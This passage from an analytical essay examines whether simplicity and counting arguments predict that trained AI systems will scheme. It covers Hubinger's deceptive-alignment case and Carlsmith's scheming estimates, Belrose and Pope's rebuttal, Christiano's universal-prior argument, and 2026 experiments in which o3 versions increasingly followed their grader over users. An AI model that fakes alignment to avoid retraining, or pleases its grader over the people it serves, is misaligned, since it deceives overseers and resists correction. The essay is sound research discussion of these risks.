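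The researchers began to test whether dense models use similar mechanisms. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and learned translations between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

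All of these tasks are easy, and Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because those looked simple. Even so, they only partly worked out the third, which tracks what type of data a variable holds. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if the method scales well, and they accept that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

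## What simplicity arguments say about a trained system's goals

Some arguments about AI risk use simplicity to predict what goals a trained system will have. The reasoning is that training finds simple solutions, and the simplest goal for a capable system to have is probably not the one its developers intended. If these arguments are correct, a system could behave perfectly throughout training and still act against its developers later.

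Simplicity arguments support conclusions about a trained system's goals only if training favours simple mechanisms as well as simple functions, and the mechanism contains something that deserves to be called a goal.

### Different reasons for the same behaviour

In 2023 Langosco and colleagues described a system trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the system learned to go right rather than to find the coin. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels fixed the problem.

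*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) supposes that developers fix every problem of this kind, so that the system fully understands what they want and does it. More examples still can't show why it behaves well. It may share the developers' goal, or it may have some other long-term goal and behave well because it expects them to retrain it otherwise. Hubinger calls the second case deceptive alignment. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls it scheming, and puts its probability at about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

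Hubinger borrows an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris, about three people who all follow the Bible.

| Kind of system | Person in the analogy | What its goal has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Jesus, who has God's own values | Everything the developers want |
| Corrigibly aligned | Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible says | How to find out what the developers want |
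| Deceptively aligned | Blaise Pascal, who wants to stay out of hell | Any long-term aim |

He then divides the description length of a system into three parts: its knowledge of the world, its method of planning, and its goal. All three systems need the same knowledge and planning ability to do well, so only their goals differ in length. The internally aligned system's goal must include the full complexity of what the developers want. The deceptive system can have the shortest possible long-term goal, perhaps to make as many paperclips as it can. That goal stays short however complicated the developers' wishes are, so a complex target makes deception relatively simpler.

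The deceptive system also has to work out that behaving well serves its goal. Hubinger replies that this adds computing time but doesn't make the system's description longer, since the system can redo the reasoning whenever it runs instead of storing the result in its weights. A training process that favoured fast computations would penalise the extra steps. He doubts that developers can rely on such a preference for speed, because among networks trained to translate text, those barely large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. But a network with fewer weights also has a shorter description, so that result could equally count against a preference for short descriptions.

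The argument also assumes that repeated training runs end up with much the same solution. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view but also considers the case where the outcome depends on the order in which a network learns things. The skull networks suggest that this order can matter a great deal. Hubinger expects deception in this case too, because a system that already plans well needs only to extend its existing goals into the future, and it then behaves as well in training as its understanding allows. Robert Kirk, commenting on the essay, doubts that this is such a small change, because a goal like "start finishing this task so a person can check it" has no obvious long-term version.

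Hubinger doesn't know how large the advantage is. Each bit doubles the odds, so if deception is favoured by 10 bits, it starts about 1,000 times as likely as the alternative. He thinks a modest change to training might reverse that, but at 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training entirely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that most current language models seem pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried about future ones.

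### How much a simpler goal would save

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". One is the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language, which depends on the language chosen. Another is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. He prefers this measure because training has to allocate parameters, and a simpler algorithm leaves more of them free for other useful work. He also warns against using "simpler" to mean only "more probable beforehand".

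He then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters has learned 10,000 or more ideas about as complicated as honesty, and that all of them together take up no more than 1 per cent of its parameters. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. If honesty takes a million, replacing it with a goal that takes only one would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

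Even this estimate is probably far too high, because the deceptive system also has to understand honesty to fake it. Once a model has learned a concept, its goal can refer to that concept without storing it again. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to learn, but it isn't obvious that a model which understands both ideas needs more parameters to pursue it. Kirk makes a similar objection to Hubinger's calculation. If a deceptive system contains a reference to the training objective for use in planning, an aligned system can use that same reference as its goal.

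References could still differ in length. Suppose the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at position 15 and *wabi-sabi* at position 125,355. Writing the first number takes 4 bits and writing the second takes 17. A deceptive system could have any long-term goal, so training could pick one near the top of the list. Carlsmith considers this the best version of the argument, though he doesn't think anyone should take the list literally. If a model has 2^50 concepts, a reference never needs more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a shorter reference saves at most 50 parameters out of a trillion.

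Whether 50 bits are negligible depends on how training favours simplicity. If simpler goals help only by leaving parameters free for other uses, saving 50 parameters makes no practical difference. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training finds a solution, a 13-bit saving multiplies the odds by about 8,000 and a 50-bit saving by about 10^15. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this kind of halving in networks with seven inputs, though they measured the complexity of whole functions, not of goals inside a large network. Carlsmith thinks Hubinger has something like this halving in mind, but Carlsmith doesn't assume that it holds.

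If training favoured simple goals that strongly, and the shortest long-term goal happened to be "maximize hydrogen", training should often produce systems with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. One could reply that concepts used often in training become easier to refer to, but the developers' intended goal and the reward are among the concepts used most, so those goals would become simpler too.

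Carlsmith notes that networks may favour simplicity because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so the preference helps them model the world accurately. That explanation would give no direct reason to expect simple goals, because no fact about the world makes one goal the correct one for a network to have. A general preference for short mechanisms might still affect goals as a side effect. He also notes that planning a deception could take additional parameters, which would cancel some or all of the saving from a simpler goal. Overall, he thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals than other systems, but that the difference may be quite small.

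### Counting goals

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals rather than their simplicity. Very many long-term goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training, but only a few goals are intended. So there are more possible schemers than aligned systems, and other things equal, training should produce a schemer. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern as inferring that an outcome is likely because most possibilities lead to it and there is no strong reason to expect anything else.

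Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that has fitted its training data could do almost anything on new examples, and only a few of those possibilities are correct. By the same reasoning, networks should nearly always fail on new examples. Take addition of two numbers with up to four digits each. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair has about 430 million digits. A vast number of wrong assignments still fit the training data after a network trains on 992 of these problems, yet networks trained this way do learn to add.

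The networks can represent the wrong answers. Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training data while rewarding them for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting goes wrong because it treats every possibility as equally likely. They reject this *principle of indifference* in general, since its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, someone who divides the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would have to give every event a probability of one half.

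Several readers answered that a better version of the argument would weight each goal by its simplicity before adding them up. One of them described counting and simplicity as two sides of the same coin. If each goal has a weight of 2^(−length), one goal of 10 bits has the same total weight as 1,024 goals of 20 bits each, so the shorter goal's simplicity exactly offsets the longer goals' greater number.

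Weighted counting also avoids the parody. Among functions that get at least 5 per cent of addition problems wrong, those that still get 992 random problems right have, on average, at most 0.95^992 of the total weight, or about 8 × 10^(−23). If correct addition takes 50 bits, its weight is about 9 × 10^(−16), roughly ten million times as much. Training examples eliminate the wrong functions but not a schemer that always behaves well in training, so weighted counting can predict both that networks will learn to add and that they may scheme.

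Another reader objected that once the possibilities are weighted, counting them adds nothing to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all the possible values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The objection seems correct, so the weighted argument depends on the accuracy of its weights, which nobody has measured for goals. The argument also assumes that the system is already capable of scheming, and the video-game system that moved right was not.

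Belrose and Pope think the weights that real networks might have count against scheming. Networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices subtle signs that it could get away with scheming. But any system that follows written instructions also has to respond very differently to "delete the file" and "don't delete the file", so this bias can't be strong enough to rule out such changes.

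They object more deeply to the idea that a network stores its goal in a separate slot, which training could fill with anything. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour, and expect networks to learn many habits that depend on context. Even an explicit internal objective may not act like a goal. They imagine a hospital system that has a language model propose plans for operations, and picks the plan that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the system would pick ones that happen to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

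The example shows that a system can run a search without having that search's objective as its own goal. It is less convincing for systems that understand the world well enough to plan in it, because the hospital's classifier understands almost nothing. Belrose and Pope estimate a probability of perhaps 0.1 per cent or less that future systems will spontaneously scheme. This is about 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, although his applies only to systems sophisticated enough to scheme. Most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about whether capable networks will have goals at all, rather than from any measurement of simplicity.

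### Preferences that behaviour can't reveal

Even if goals are patterns in behaviour, looking for the simplest goal that explains everything a system or person does may not find them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that this method fails for people. People make mistakes, so explaining what someone does requires both a set of preferences and a *planner*, which turns preferences into actions, mistakes included. The same behaviour always fits several such pairs.

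Take a smoker who says she wants to quit but keeps lighting cigarettes.

| Explanation | Preferences | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary one | She wants to quit | Sensible, but gives in to temptation |
| Perfectly rational | She wants to do exactly what she does | Always picks the best action |
| Perfectly perverse | She wants to avoid exactly what she does | Always picks the worst action |
| Indifferent | None | Follows fixed responses to each situation |

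All four explanations predict every cigarette she smokes, and every one she would smoke in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer can't separate them. Simplicity can't reliably separate them either. Suppose the ordinary explanation is a million-bit program that computes what she would do in any situation. A few more lines can turn it into the perfectly rational explanation by defining her preferences as doing whatever the program outputs and adding a planner that always picks the best action. If those lines take 200 bits, the perfectly rational explanation takes at most 1,000,200. The perverse and indifferent explanations need only similar additions.

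The absurd explanations may even be shorter than the ordinary one. A program can reproduce her behaviour without recording which of her actions were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the ordinary explanation probably contains extra information of this kind. Yet someone who wants to help her would offer nicotine patches if they accepted one explanation and more cigarettes if they accepted another.

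The main objection is that the same reasoning seems to imply that physics is impossible, which nobody believes. Physicists explain observations with laws and starting conditions, and someone could always replace the laws with a program, only slightly longer, that computes the whole record and plays it back. But physicists can set up new starting conditions, for which the recording makes no prediction, whereas the smoker's four explanations agree about every possible experiment on her behaviour.

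The theorem covers only behaviour, so other evidence could help. If a person's brain has one part that assigns value and another that plans, a description of both would favour some explanations of her behaviour over others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, for example when they take regret as a sign that someone acted against her own wishes. The result therefore rules out learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not learning them with a modest amount of extra evidence or assumptions.

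Developers also couldn't work out what a trained system wants, if it wants anything, from just a complete record of its actions and a preference for short explanations. They would need to look at its mechanism or make assumptions of their own.

### Agents inside short programs

In a 2016 essay on Solomonoff's prior over programs, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the shortest programs that fit some data may contain agents with goals of their own.

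Suppose someone uses Solomonoff's prior to predict the data from a camera. One program might simulate our universe and output what the camera records. It must specify the laws of physics, which are short, and the camera's location in the history of the universe, which may take many bits. Another program simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings realize that programs like theirs influence anyone who relies on the prior. They work out what the camera will record and arrange for their universe to output the same data. Once the user trusts the predictions, the beings change one that will affect an important decision.

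The rival program can be shorter because the beings narrow down which data streams to target, leaving less for the program to specify. In an example with invented numbers, the honest program might take 400 bits for the laws of physics and 300 to locate the camera, for a total of 700. The rival might also take 400 bits for its laws, plus 50 to say where its output appears. The beings would concentrate on the data streams that matter most to someone's decisions, so picking out this camera from their targets might take only another 150 bits. The rival's total would then be 600 bits, giving it about 10^30 times the weight of the honest program.

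Solomonoff's theorem still limits the total error the beings can cause. For a 700-bit source, the total expected squared error is at most about 243, however clever the beings are, because their program loses weight with each false prediction once the true data arrive. But the theorem doesn't restrict when the errors occur. The bound is much less reassuring when the beings can choose the timing, since a single error at the wrong moment could be a disaster.

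The usual objection is that no real learner resembles Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff's prior puts no limit on computing time, but a neural network has far too little to simulate a universe until life evolves. Belrose and Pope suspect that Christiano's speculation about this prior inspired much of the writing on scheming. Carlsmith doubts that such arguments deserve much weight, if any, and leaves them out of his analysis.

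The objection is strong against inferring anything directly about today's networks from Christiano's argument. But his argument does show that a mechanism with a short description can still be harmful. With unlimited time, the shortest program for predicting a camera's output could simulate a civilization, much as the shortest program for perfect chess runs a search too long to finish in practice.

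### What reinforcement learning favours

Most of these arguments predate any direct measurement of how goals change in training. Experiments in 2026 tested a different goal from scheming, *reward-seeking*, in which a model aims for whatever produces its reward rather than for doing the task. A reward-seeker may aim only for a high score on the current task, whereas a schemer behaves well for the sake of something later.

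In July, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another, then checked whose preference the model followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more, which suggests that the training itself had made the model more inclined to satisfy whatever scores it.

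*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and found no shift towards the grader. The two models differ too much for this to refute the original result, but it does mean reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

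Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a theory of why some traits spread during such training. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

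A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training runs for 1,000 rounds, and each round multiplies by 1.01 the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment. A general strategy works in every environment, while a local habit works in only one. The general strategy is 10 bits more complex than each habit, so it starts with 1/1,024 of a habit's weight.

| Number of environments | Final weight of the general strategy, relative to each habit |
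|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 7.6 |

The general strategy never catches up when there is only one environment, but it overtakes the habits when there are four environments, because each habit then gets only a share of the 1,000 rounds. The more complex strategy wins here simply because training reinforces it more often.

So neither the experiment nor the theory shows that training prefers simple goals. Højmark and colleagues measured whom a model tries to please, not how many bits it takes to describe its goal. Varied training might also favour a general strategy because it is simpler, since one strategy for 100 environments may well take fewer bits to describe than 100 separate habits. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare strategies that earn reward equally often but differ in description length.
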